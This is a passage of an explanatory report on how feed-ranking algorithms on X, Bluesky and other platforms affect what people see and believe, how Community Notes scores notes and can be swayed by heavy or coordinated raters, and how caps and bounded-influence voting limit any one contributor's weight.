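Overall, users wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06 SD), but they wanted to see its political tweets less than the chronological ones (0.18 SD). Milli and colleagues therefore simulated a third feed based on what people said they wanted. They gave each of the roughly 20 tweets a user rated a score of 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The feed consisted of the ten tweets with the highest scores.

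This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's opponents. It showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side but no fewer on the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, they removed much of the hostility and satisfied users just as well. They could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

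### When arguing counts as interest

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared X's feed with users' values. In September and October 2024 they collected posts from the feeds of 715 American users, who also completed a questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tolerance and dominance. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, while posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them.

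Replies seem to be part of the reason. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the algorithm appeared to give replies more weight than other reactions. Arguing with extremists may therefore lead the algorithm to show a user more extremist posts. The pattern was strongest among Democrats. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that replies caused the mismatch. Epstein did not know why Democrats were more affected, but X may simply have had more right-wing posts for them to argue with.

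X may have reduced the problem since the study. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, agreed in August 2026 that angry replies had brought people more ragebait. He said that X had recently multiplied the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts by 15, and that this had cut ragebait by an "order of magnitude".

Neither audit can show whether months of such posts change people's politics. That requires an experiment.

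### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned setting for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the experiment could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

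| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Turned algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Turned algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Followed a political activist | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.5% | 11.8% |

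Turning the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions. It also increased their use of X. Turning it off had no significant effect on their views. That group was three times as large, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect. Neither change had a measurable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

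A smaller group of participants let the researchers record the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. The algorithm cut news outlets' share of posts from 27% to 11% and raised political activists' share from 21.5% to 27.3%. Activists are often zealous contributors, so this is fairly direct evidence that the ranking favoured such people. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones, although liberal posts remained more common.

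Gauthier and colleagues think turning the algorithm off did so little because of the accounts people follow. People who had turned it on were more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear after a switch back to the chronological feed. That feed would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had used the chronological setting throughout.

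This is plausible, but the people who originally chose the chronological feed may also have been easier to influence. Weighting the two groups to have similar demographics did not change the results, but it cannot rule out differences in personality. The rise in follows was smaller than the shift in views about Trump or Ukraine, so part of the shift probably came directly from the posts people saw. The conservative direction of the effects may be specific to X in 2023, and they appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

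### A Bluesky feed that demotes heavy posters

Gauthier and colleagues could only compare the settings X offered. Bluesky lets outsiders write their own feeds, so Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) could build every ranking they tested in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. They recruited 2,000 active American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, they assigned each person an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a feed that reduced the reach of extreme heavy posters. Of the 2,000, 1,834 opened their assigned feed and 1,475 completed the study, with similar dropout rates in the three groups.

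The researchers called the third feed "diversified extremity" and built it as follows:

1. Collect public posts in English, and remove spam, bots, hate speech and sexual content.
2. Take the posts that had drawn the most engagement in the past day and week, and find those most similar to posts the user had already liked.
3. Use an AI model to identify posts about politics or social issues, and classifiers from Google to estimate how likely readers are to find each post toxic or constructive.
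4. Identify "super posters", people who had posted more than five times in 24 hours. This was roughly the most active 1% of users.
5. Rank posts by expected engagement, but move political posts down if they are toxic or come from a super poster, and up if they are constructive.
6. Take half the feed from accounts the user follows and half from other accounts.

The adjustment in step 5 is a weighted sum:

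$$\alpha P(\text{toxic}) + \beta P(\text{constructive}) + \gamma S$$

Here *S* is 1 for a super poster and 0 for anyone else, and the Greek letters are weights. A pilot version, which left out the super-poster term, shows how gentle such an adjustment can be. It ranked posts by

$$\frac{0.965\,P(\text{toxic}) + 1.02\,P(\text{constructive})}{P(\text{toxic}) + P(\text{constructive})} \times \ln(\text{likes})$$

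Suppose one post has an 80% chance of being toxic and a 10% chance of being constructive, and another has a 10% chance of being toxic and an 80% chance of being constructive. The fraction is about 0.97 for the first post and 1.01 for the second. If the constructive post has 1,000 likes, the toxic one needs about 1,360 to rank equally. A popular toxic post could still reach the top of the pilot feed.

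The count of posts reset every day because the researchers wanted to stop people from dominating a conversation at a particular moment. The rule therefore limits bursts of activity more than steady zeal. Someone who posted a dozen times during a televised debate would lose reach, but someone who posted five times a day for the same cause all year would not. The rule also doesn't depend on how extreme a person's opinions are.

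Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes the feed as only turning down the loudest accounts, with no instruction to moderate content. That seems inconsistent with the formula, which directly lowers the ranking of toxic posts. Because the feed limited heavy posters and lowered toxic posts at the same time, the experiment cannot show the effect of limiting heavy posters alone.

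### What Bluesky users saw

The engagement feed contained much more contentious material than the chronological one. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that moral outrage and political content rose the most, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80% probably applies to outrage.

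Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts were political, so a 57% increase would raise the number in a feed of 100 posts from about 24 to 38.

Across the study, toxic posts came disproportionately from accounts people didn't follow. At the peak, 15.8% of posts from those accounts were toxic, compared with 10% of posts from accounts they followed. This fits the idea that a few very active people, reacting to one another, push posts to a much larger audience.

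Bluesky's daily activity also grew more than tenfold between August and December 2024, and in a sample of users, those who had joined since September expressed slightly more outrage than earlier members. Random assignment keeps the comparison between feeds fair, but the larger gap after the election may be partly due to these new users, not just the election result.

The third feed showed less outrage, less toxicity and less political content than the engagement feed. It still contained more contentious material than Bluesky as a whole, perhaps because it selected from posts that were already popular. The chronological feed matched Bluesky's averages most closely.

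However, those averages count posts rather than people, as does a chronological feed. A feed that matched the opinions of Bluesky's users might look quite different from one that matched its posts. A referee who reviewed Brady's plan before the experiment made a related point, that the researchers could simply show people random posts if they wanted a representative feed.

The third feed, which demoted heavy posters, contained slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed, even though its formula rewarded them. One reason was that about 10% of constructive posts also expressed outrage, which the engagement feed amplified. Another was that the super posters in the two ranked feeds wrote more constructive posts than other people as well as more toxic ones, so limiting their reach removed some careful political argument along with the abuse.

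### What Bluesky users believed and did

People with the engagement feed thought other users were less tolerant of toxic political posts than they really were. On a scale from −50 (very inappropriate) to 50 (very appropriate), they put other users' tolerance about 5 points lower than people with the chronological feed did, and the chronological group was close to the truth. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people who saw more toxic posts would conclude that others found such posts acceptable.

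Brady suggested to Kellogg Insight that toxic posts often start fights, and that people who see the fights infer that the community disapproves. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", which would be the reverse error. The study's own figures support the Kellogg Insight version, in which users overestimated others' disapproval.

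The chronological group overestimated the share of posts that were toxic by about 33 percentage points, and the share that were political by about 37. Before the election, the engagement group's estimates were 3 to 4 points lower, and so slightly more accurate, even though its feed contained more of both kinds of post. Eight weeks with a different feed changed this large error only slightly. The error resembles the one Lee and colleagues found when they asked Americans about toxic accounts on Reddit.

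The engagement feed did make people think that Democrats and Republicans disliked each other more, particularly after the election. The third feed gave people a more accurate idea than the engagement feed did of how acceptable others found toxic posts. After the election, its users also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than the engagement group did.

The enjoyment result is encouraging for platforms, but it comes from survey answers. The three groups logged in about equally often, as expected, because participants had agreed to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. The study therefore cannot show whether people would have stayed on Bluesky if they were free to leave.

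Although the engagement feed showed people more outrage, the type of feed did not significantly change how much they posted, liked or shared. Few participants reacted to contentious posts. A supplementary analysis found some differences, but they had no clear pattern. Compared with the chronological group, the engagement group reacted slightly more to posts about social groups and less to toxic posts.

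Nor did the feeds make people's opinions more extreme. Across six issues, including abortion and gun control, differences between the groups were about one point or less on a 100-point scale. But the study could have missed a small effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations with a single survey, an experiment needs roughly this many people in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

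Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD would require nearly 18,000 people per group. Brady and colleagues had about 490. Weekly surveys reduce the number required, but probably not by enough. One referee had warned of this because earlier feed experiments had typically found effects well below 0.1 SD.

### Meta's null results and YouTube's recommendations

Larger experiments had already found little effect on attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran separate experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, reduced reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources and removed political ads. None of these changes measurably altered polarization. People given the chronological feed saw different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes stayed the same.

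Gauthier and colleagues give a reason why the Meta experiment does not prove that feeds have no political effect. It turned the algorithm off for people who had already used it, perhaps for years. Turning X's algorithm off had no effect either, but turning it on did. However, Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 had different content and owners, so turning on Facebook's algorithm might not have had an effect.

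Another concern is that YouTube's recommendations might lead people step by step towards extremism. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, using 100,000 "sock puppets", automated browsers that imitate viewers. Each watched 100 videos with one political slant, from very left to very right, and then recorded what YouTube recommended.

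To measure slant, the researchers looked at who had tweeted about each video and which well-known partisans those people followed. If the tweeters' lists contained *R* follows of right-wing figures and *L* of left-wing ones, then

$$\text{slant} = \frac{R-L}{R+L}$$

A video with 40 right-wing follows and 10 left-wing ones would score 0.6, where the "very right" category begins. This measure has its own participation bias, because people who tweet about a political video may be more partisan than those who only watch it.

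YouTube mostly recommended videos that matched the political leaning of the sock-puppet accounts. The first video on the homepage was very left for 58% of very-left puppets, and very right for 65.5% of very-right ones. The videos became only slightly more extreme as the puppets followed successive recommendations. Videos from channels that researchers had classed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations, but about a third of all puppets, and up to 40% of the very-right group, were recommended at least one.

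The audit used sock puppets, which are automated accounts that watch whatever video comes next. Real viewers can lose interest or go looking for something worse, so the audit shows what YouTube offered, but not what viewers chose or came to believe.

### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

Researchers have had more success changing attitudes with feeds designed for that purpose. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange hostile political posts on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that 1,256 Democrats and Republicans took part. After ten days with fewer hostile posts near the top, participants' feelings towards the two parties were about 2 points closer together on a 100-point scale.

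Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test with 9,386 people from September 2024 to February 2025. Their extension changed feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X all at once. A control group kept the normal rankings, while everyone else received one of five alternatives:

| Alternative ranking | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts and lower toxic ones | Fell by 0.042 SD |
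| Add news from reliable outlets of varied politics | Fell by 0.044 SD |
| Only raise constructive posts | No significant change |
| Show posts that challenge stereotypes about the parties | No significant change |
| Show political posts likely to interest both parties | No significant change |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarization, so the alternatives without a significant result may still have had a small effect. Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points. That gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the narrowing reversed about two and a half years of widening. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

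The alternatives had no significant effect on support for political violence, empathy for opponents or knowledge of the news. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds a day more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly in the groups that received added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. This differs from the enjoyment result on Bluesky, so a less hostile feed is not always more pleasant. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, which probably made the effects smaller.

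A controlled online study also found that people can enjoy a feed that misleads them. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment by Burton and colleagues, published in 2026. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Then 1,000 others gave their own beliefs, read three of the posts and answered again. The researchers chose those posts in one of five ways:

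- at random
- by total engagement
- by approval from the reader's own political side
- by approval from both sides
- by how much the posts were likely to improve the group's accuracy

Posts popular with the reader's own side left people with the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, but readers rated those posts as more insightful. Posts that both sides approved of increased agreement on some topics. Posts chosen for accuracy improved factual judgments compared with posts chosen at random or for engagement. Reading three posts in an experiment is very different from scrolling for months, but the ratings suggest a problem for feeds based on what people say they want. Milli and colleagues found that users did not want the political tweets an engagement algorithm chose, whereas these readers valued the posts that misled them.

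### Which outcomes move

Changing a feed's ranking reliably changes what people see, often by a lot. On Twitter, X and Bluesky, engagement ranking showed people more political or hostile content than a chronological feed did, whether researchers audited the platform's own ranking or built one themselves. Changing the ranking can also affect how much people use a platform and whom they follow.

Changes in what people think are much smaller and less consistent. Feelings towards opponents moved by a point or two when researchers designed feeds to change those feelings, but not when they turned X's or Meta's algorithm on or off. Turning on X's algorithm shifted policy views without measurably changing which party people supported. On Bluesky, a large increase in outrage had no significant effect on how much participants posted, liked or shared.

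These experiments probably miss an important effect of ranking on what people write. Each changed the feeds of a few thousand people, while almost everyone who wrote the posts was unaffected. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, its most active users, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect this to reduce polarization further. It could also have the opposite effect if heavy posters learned to spread their posts over several days or accounts.

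## Community Notes: requiring agreement between opponents

Engagement-based ranking lets a small group win by reacting more than everyone else. Bridging-based ranking rewards approval from people who usually disagree with one another, so enthusiasm from one side should not be enough to win. The best-documented example is Community Notes, which adds corrections and context to misleading posts on X. Twitter launched it as Birdwatch in January 2021. X publishes the code and the ratings, so researchers can rerun Community Notes' decisions and see what would have changed them. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a similar feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

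### How X scores a note

X users can join Community Notes if their account is at least six months old, has a verified phone number and has no recent violations of X's rules. A note is a short text attached to a post, often with a link to a source. Other members rate it helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). New members can only rate notes until they earn the right to write them by rating reliably.

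At first only members can see the note. It effectively needs ten ratings before X will show it to everyone, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by people who work on the system. X keeps updating the score for about two weeks, so a published note can disappear again.

In a simple majority vote, the side that turned up in greater numbers would decide. X instead predicts each rating from four parts:

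$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\hat{r}_{un}$ is person *u*'s predicted rating of note *n*, and $\mu$ is the overall mean. The rater intercept $i_u$ is higher for people who rate every note generously. The rater factor $f_u$ and the note factor $f_n$ place the person and the note on the same scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. The note intercept $i_n$ is how much people like the note beyond what their generosity and viewpoint would predict. X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

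The Community Notes software infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings, without any data on their politics. It starts with a mostly empty table that has a row for every rater and a column for every note. It then uses a method called matrix factorization to search for the numbers that best reproduce the ratings in the table. Raters who tend to agree end up with similar numbers, and Li and Bakker report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) that the resulting scale closely matches political ideology.

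The search also penalises large numbers. For each note the penalty is

$$0.15\,i_n^2 + 0.03\,f_n^2$$

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, point out that the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors. The software therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can. X's basic rule is to publish a note if its intercept is above 0.4 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5.

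Suppose the overall mean is 0.17 and all raters are equally generous, with rater intercepts of zero. Left-wing raters have a factor of −1 and right-wing raters a factor of 1. Each note has so many ratings that the penalties matter only for choosing between equally good fits.

| Ratings | Note intercept | Note factor | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right in equal numbers, all "helpful" | 0.83 | 0 | Yes |
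| Left only, all "helpful" | 0.14 | −0.69 | No |
| Left "helpful", right "not helpful", in equal numbers | 0.33 | −0.50 | No |

The intercept and the factor together have to make up the difference between 0.17 and the actual ratings. When both sides approve, the intercept has to supply the whole missing 0.83, because a factor that raised the prediction for the left would lower it for the right. When only the left has rated the note, the intercept and the factor can share the 0.83. The penalty is smallest when the factor supplies five times as much as the intercept, which leaves the intercept with a sixth of 0.83, or 0.14, even if the note receives another thousand left-wing ratings.

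If a tenth of the raters were right-wing and also found the note helpful, the intercept would rise to 0.83. A few ratings from opponents therefore raise the intercept more than any number from supporters. Ratings from people with no history have the same advantage, because the software treats a new rater as neutral until it has enough ratings to place them. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) identifies this as a weakness, since it makes a partisan with few past ratings look impartial.

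The formula has no term for whether a note is true. The note in the last row of the table could be a partisan smear or an accurate correction that one side refuses to accept. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes using data on political views in 13 countries. They conclude that the system does too little about polarizing posts, which are often the ones where a correction matters most.

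### A fifth of raters, four fifths of ratings

*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, a preprint by Nudo and colleagues, examines about 184 million ratings that 1.3 million people made between 2021 and 2025. About a fifth of raters gave 80% of the ratings, and the Gini coefficient was 0.78. The yearly coefficient rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.78 in 2022, and was 0.81, 0.79 and 0.79 in the next three years. Concentration has therefore been roughly stable since 2022, which doesn't support the preprint's conclusion that activity has become increasingly concentrated as the program has grown.

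Each person can rate a note only once, so heavy raters gain influence by rating more notes, and they are selective about which ones. Nudo and colleagues studied ratings of notes on posts by about 39,000 accounts with a known party. Their fitted curve implies that someone who has made 1,000 such ratings has rated notes on posts by about 340 different accounts, compared with nearly 590 if the accounts had been shuffled at random.

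To estimate a rater's politics, the researchers counted approval of a critical note as a sign of opposition to the party of the post's author, and disapproval as a sign of support. Raters overall were close to balanced, with a slight Democratic lean. The most active tenth was the most polarized and leaned Republican. The distance between the two political camps, measured in units of their spread, rose from 2.8 among the least active tenth to 4.2 among the most active.

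Part of that rise may come from the measurement. The researchers included people with as few as 30 ratings, whose noisy scores make the two camps harder to tell apart. The method would also class someone as a partisan for approving accurate notes if most of those notes happened to be on one party's posts.

### What changes without the heaviest raters

Nudo and colleagues then ran X's published code on the full data and again without the most active raters, and compared the results. When they removed ten of these raters, 4,587 of 152,565 published notes, or about 3%, lost their "helpful" status. Another 7,768 notes lost their "not helpful" status, under which X hides a note behind an extra click.

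Removing 10,000 people had a larger effect, which was greatest for notes rated "not helpful". Only 69% of the notes that had this status in either run had it in both. The preprint describes the people removed as 0.007% of raters, but 10,000 out of 1.3 million is about 0.8%, so the figure seems to be a fraction written as a percentage.

The preprint reports no comparison run in which the researchers removed the same number of ratings at random. Any loss of ratings would change some results, because the penalties pull a note's score towards zero and have more effect when the note has fewer ratings. Many notes also score close to the cut-off of 0.4. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, studied about 105,000 notes by first-time authors, and nearly 10,000 scored within 0.065 of the cut-off.

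Some of the 3% may therefore come from losing data, regardless of who the ten people were. Even so, that would be a lot of notes depending on ten volunteers out of 1.3 million. But the simulation does not show that the ten used their influence to favour a party, or that the notes they helped to publish were worse than others. It also assumes that nobody else would have rated more if the ten had left.

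### After a note appears

In ratings data up to July 2024, Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of the 43,782 published notes later disappeared. Publication brings in new raters. The number of ratings jumped by 39% as soon as a note went public, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared.

Newcomers who had usually agreed with the note's author became more favourable, while those who had usually disagreed became less so. These opponents gave only 8% of the ratings in the hours around publication. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the opponents' later ratings, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

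Chuai and colleagues blame polarized or strategic rating, and they note that opponents marked down even notes that cited high-quality sources. This gives their explanation some support, but leaving out a note's harshest critics will raise almost any score. Some of these notes may have crossed the threshold early by chance, then fallen below it as more people rated them. A bridging system is supposed to take opponents' ratings into account, and we cannot tell from the data which opponents were acting in bad faith.

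Some of the voting against notes was clearly organised. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, whose owner had posted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note refuting the story became public after about three hours. The channel then asked subscribers to rate the note "not helpful", and the note disappeared within about a day. Journalists found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and one other. Nobody can be sure that the appeal caused this note to disappear, because nearly a third of notes disappear anyway.

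### Simulated saboteurs

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), Truong, Wu and colleagues tested how many saboteurs the system can withstand. They invented 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, and decided in advance how helpful and how biased each note was. They then ran X's code on 1.8 million simulated ratings and checked which helpful notes it published.

When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating, the algorithm published no helpful notes. Attackers who marked down only notes with one political slant had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of those notes, and notes with the opposite slant were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

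X tries to filter out saboteurs by dropping anyone whose ratings match the final outcome less than two thirds of the time. This worked while saboteurs were rare, but once they made up more than about 12% of raters, they changed enough outcomes that their ratings passed the filter.

Twelve percent of X's raters would be more than 150,000 people. A real attack might need fewer, because the simulation spread the saboteurs across all the notes, whereas people running a Telegram channel can send its subscribers to a single note. On the other hand, the simulated saboteurs always knew which notes were helpful, and real ones would make mistakes.

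Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm failed to publish roughly 30% to 40% of helpful notes, and more than 80% when raters differed widely in how generously they rated. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it missed only 1.3%. The two tests also differed in other ways, but they suggest that a shortage of ratings causes many of these failures.

Goyal and colleagues propose weighting raters by how closely their past ratings track notes' estimated quality, after removing the effect of ideology. On 45 million real ratings, this method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. They measured accuracy as agreement with the estimate from all the ratings, since nobody has an independent list of good notes.

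### A few authors write most published notes

A few authors also write a large share of the notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues' updated study, with data up to June 2026, found that the top 1% of authors had written 36% of all helpful notes since 2024, and the top 7.5% had written half. In 2024 alone, the top 1% wrote almost a third, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*. Some of the increase may come from AI accounts. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) counted all notes, published or not, and found that the top 10% of authors had written 58%.

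A prolific author has less power than these shares suggest, because a note still needs approval from both sides. But prolific authors do control which posts get a note, and the system depends on them continuing to write. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

Only about one note in ten is published. To find out whether this drives authors away, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared new authors whose first note scored just above the cut-off for publication with those whose first note just missed it. They estimated that publication raised the chance of writing a second note by 9.6 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from −3.3 to 23.5, so there may be no effect.

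### Whether published notes work

Published notes are usually accurate. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be correct. Notes also change what people do. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Another study found that notes roughly doubled the odds that an author would delete a misleading post.

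Notes arrive late. Truong and colleagues report an average delay of 26 hours, and *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. If a note cuts the remaining fifth by 46%, it reduces total engagement by only about 9%. Requiring opponents to agree protects the system from one-sided enthusiasm, but it also delays notes and so weakens their effect.

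### AI authors and human raters

X has tried to speed up Community Notes with AI. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run programs that write notes, while people still rate them. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 24 active AI accounts up to March 2026. They wrote 7.4% of all notes, and people rated 18% of these helpful, more than double the rate for human notes. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all published notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

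Even eight accounts may overstate the number of authors, since one developer can run several. Miller and colleagues report that a single program run by their team at X, the Community Writer, produced 52% of published notes in June 2026. It used only 22% of the ratings, partly because it withdraws notes that are doing badly.

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. Among raters near the political centre, the AI notes scored about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. The advantage shrank towards both extremes, and their fitted model implies that raters well to the right preferred the human notes. Raters were more likely to describe the AI notes as neutral in tone and well sourced. But X published only 13% of the AI notes, against 18% of the human notes, apparently because the AI notes arrived later and collected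 fewer ratings.

X gives AI writers a daily quota based on their hit rate, which is the share of their notes that succeed minus the share that raters reject. A program with a 10% hit rate can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. This discourages spam, but it also gives developers a reason to avoid posts on which the two sides are unlikely to agree. The Community Writer uses a model to predict which posts will end up with a published note, and works on those first. AI could therefore add many notes without doing much about the polarizing posts that bridging already neglects.

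Miller and colleagues credit AI writers with helping to raise the number of helpful notes per day by 86% in about a year. Of the posts with a published note in June 2026, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. People now publish far fewer notes than they did at their peak, but AI can't be the only reason, because the number of active authors was already falling in 2025, before the first AI writer joined.

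## Limiting how much one contributor can count

Community Notes lets each member rate a note only once, but many systems that learn from posts, clicks or comparisons have no such limit. The simplest remedy is a cap on the number of items a system uses from each contributor. In the 1,000-person forum, 38% of members support the view, but 62% of the items do. The table shows how various caps would change that figure, and what would happen if the newcomer then posted 240 items against the view:

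| Items counted per person | Apparent support | After the newcomer's 240 items |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 62% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 59.8% |
| 2 | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 49.9% |

Even a loose cap stops one person from flooding the forum. The accidental skew shrinks much more slowly as the cap tightens, and no cap can bring the view's share of posts below 50%, because half of the people who post support it. A developer who mainly fears manipulation can therefore choose a generous limit, such as the 250 tweets per user for each label that Arango and colleagues allowed in their hate-speech data.

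Capping each contributor at one item discards 600 of the forum's 1,000 items, but by Kish's formula it raises the effective sample size from about 294 equally weighted people to 400.

### Averaging within each person

Suppose someone writes 30 posts for a policy and 10 against it. A cap of one would keep a single post, which might point either way. Averaging within each person first uses all 40 posts and gives that person a score of 0.75. The system then averages the scores of all *m* contributors:

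$$\bar{y}_{\text{people}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} y_{ij}\right)$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is 1 if item *j* by person *i* supports the policy and 0 otherwise. A developer could do the same for a reward model by dividing the loss on each comparison by the number of comparisons its rater made. This would reverse the result in the earlier example of cautious and blunt answers.

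Forty posts reveal a person's opinion more reliably than one, but this justifies only a small departure from equal weights. If one person's posts vary as much as different people's opinions do, and activity is unrelated to opinion, the most precise estimate gives someone with *n* posts a weight proportional to *n*/(*n* + 1). A person with 40 posts would then count about twice as much as a person with one.

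### Twitter trends with one vote each

Chakraborty, Patro and colleagues (2018), in *Equality of Voice*, tested a limit of this kind on Twitter's trending hashtags from July 2017. They treated each 15-minute interval as an election and each use of a hashtag as a vote for it. Only 35% of participants voted just once, while the others used several hashtags or repeated the same one. The data was a 1% sample of American tweets, which would rarely include two tweets by the same person within 15 minutes, so many of the extra votes probably came from single tweets with several hashtags.

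The researchers picked winners twice, first by counting every vote and then by counting only one vote per person, for the hashtag that person had used most. To judge the results, they estimated how 300,000 users would rank the candidate hashtags, based on the accounts those users followed. They counted a user as disliking a hashtag if it fell in the bottom tenth of that user's estimated ranking.

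When every vote counted, an average of 25% of users disliked the winning hashtags. With one vote per person, about 5% did. The average would be 10% for hashtags chosen at random, so counting every vote did worse than random choice. Chakraborty and colleagues did not know whether Twitter counted repeat votes. The share of users who disliked Twitter's actual trends was also about 5%, and these trends overlapped most with the one-vote-per-person results, which suggests that Twitter was not simply adding up every vote.

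The rankings were only estimates, which the researchers checked against the choices of ten volunteers.

Limiting each person to one vote does not always keep out a hashtag that most people dislike. Chakraborty and colleagues give an example with 100 voters and two places to fill. Four moderate hashtags receive 30, 20, 19 and 9 votes. An extreme one receives 22 and takes second place because the other 78 voters split their votes among the moderate hashtags, even though all 78 rank it last.

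The single transferable vote, a voting method that uses everyone's full ranking, can fix this. Suppose 100 voters are filling two places, and five hashtags get 30, 22, 20, 19 and 9 first-choice votes. A hashtag needs 34 votes to win, so none wins at first, and the one with 9 drops out. If its voters all ranked the leader second, the leader wins with 39 votes, 5 more than it needs. If those 5 go to the hashtag with 19, it rises to 24, and the hashtag with 20 is now last and drops out. If its votes also go to the hashtag with 24, that hashtag wins the second place with 44. But nobody will rank a thousand hashtags, so a platform would have to guess most of the rankings.

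### Why the mean and the median both fail

If only one person rates an obscure video, a rule of one vote per person gives that person complete control over its score. A stronger remedy is bounded influence, which limits how far any one person can move a result, however few others take part.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, define it by comparing the result with and without each person. If $V_a$ is the score of item *a*, then for every person *i* and every possible set of ratings,

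$$\left|V_a(\text{everyone}) - V_a(\text{everyone except } i)\right| \le L$$

The designer chooses *L*. Ten people working together can move a score by at most 10*L*, even if nobody else has rated the item.

The mean does not meet this condition. If four people rate a video 0, a fifth who wants an average of 5 can submit a rating of 25. A maximum rating of 10 would limit the average to 2 in this case, but a video's only rater would still decide its whole score.

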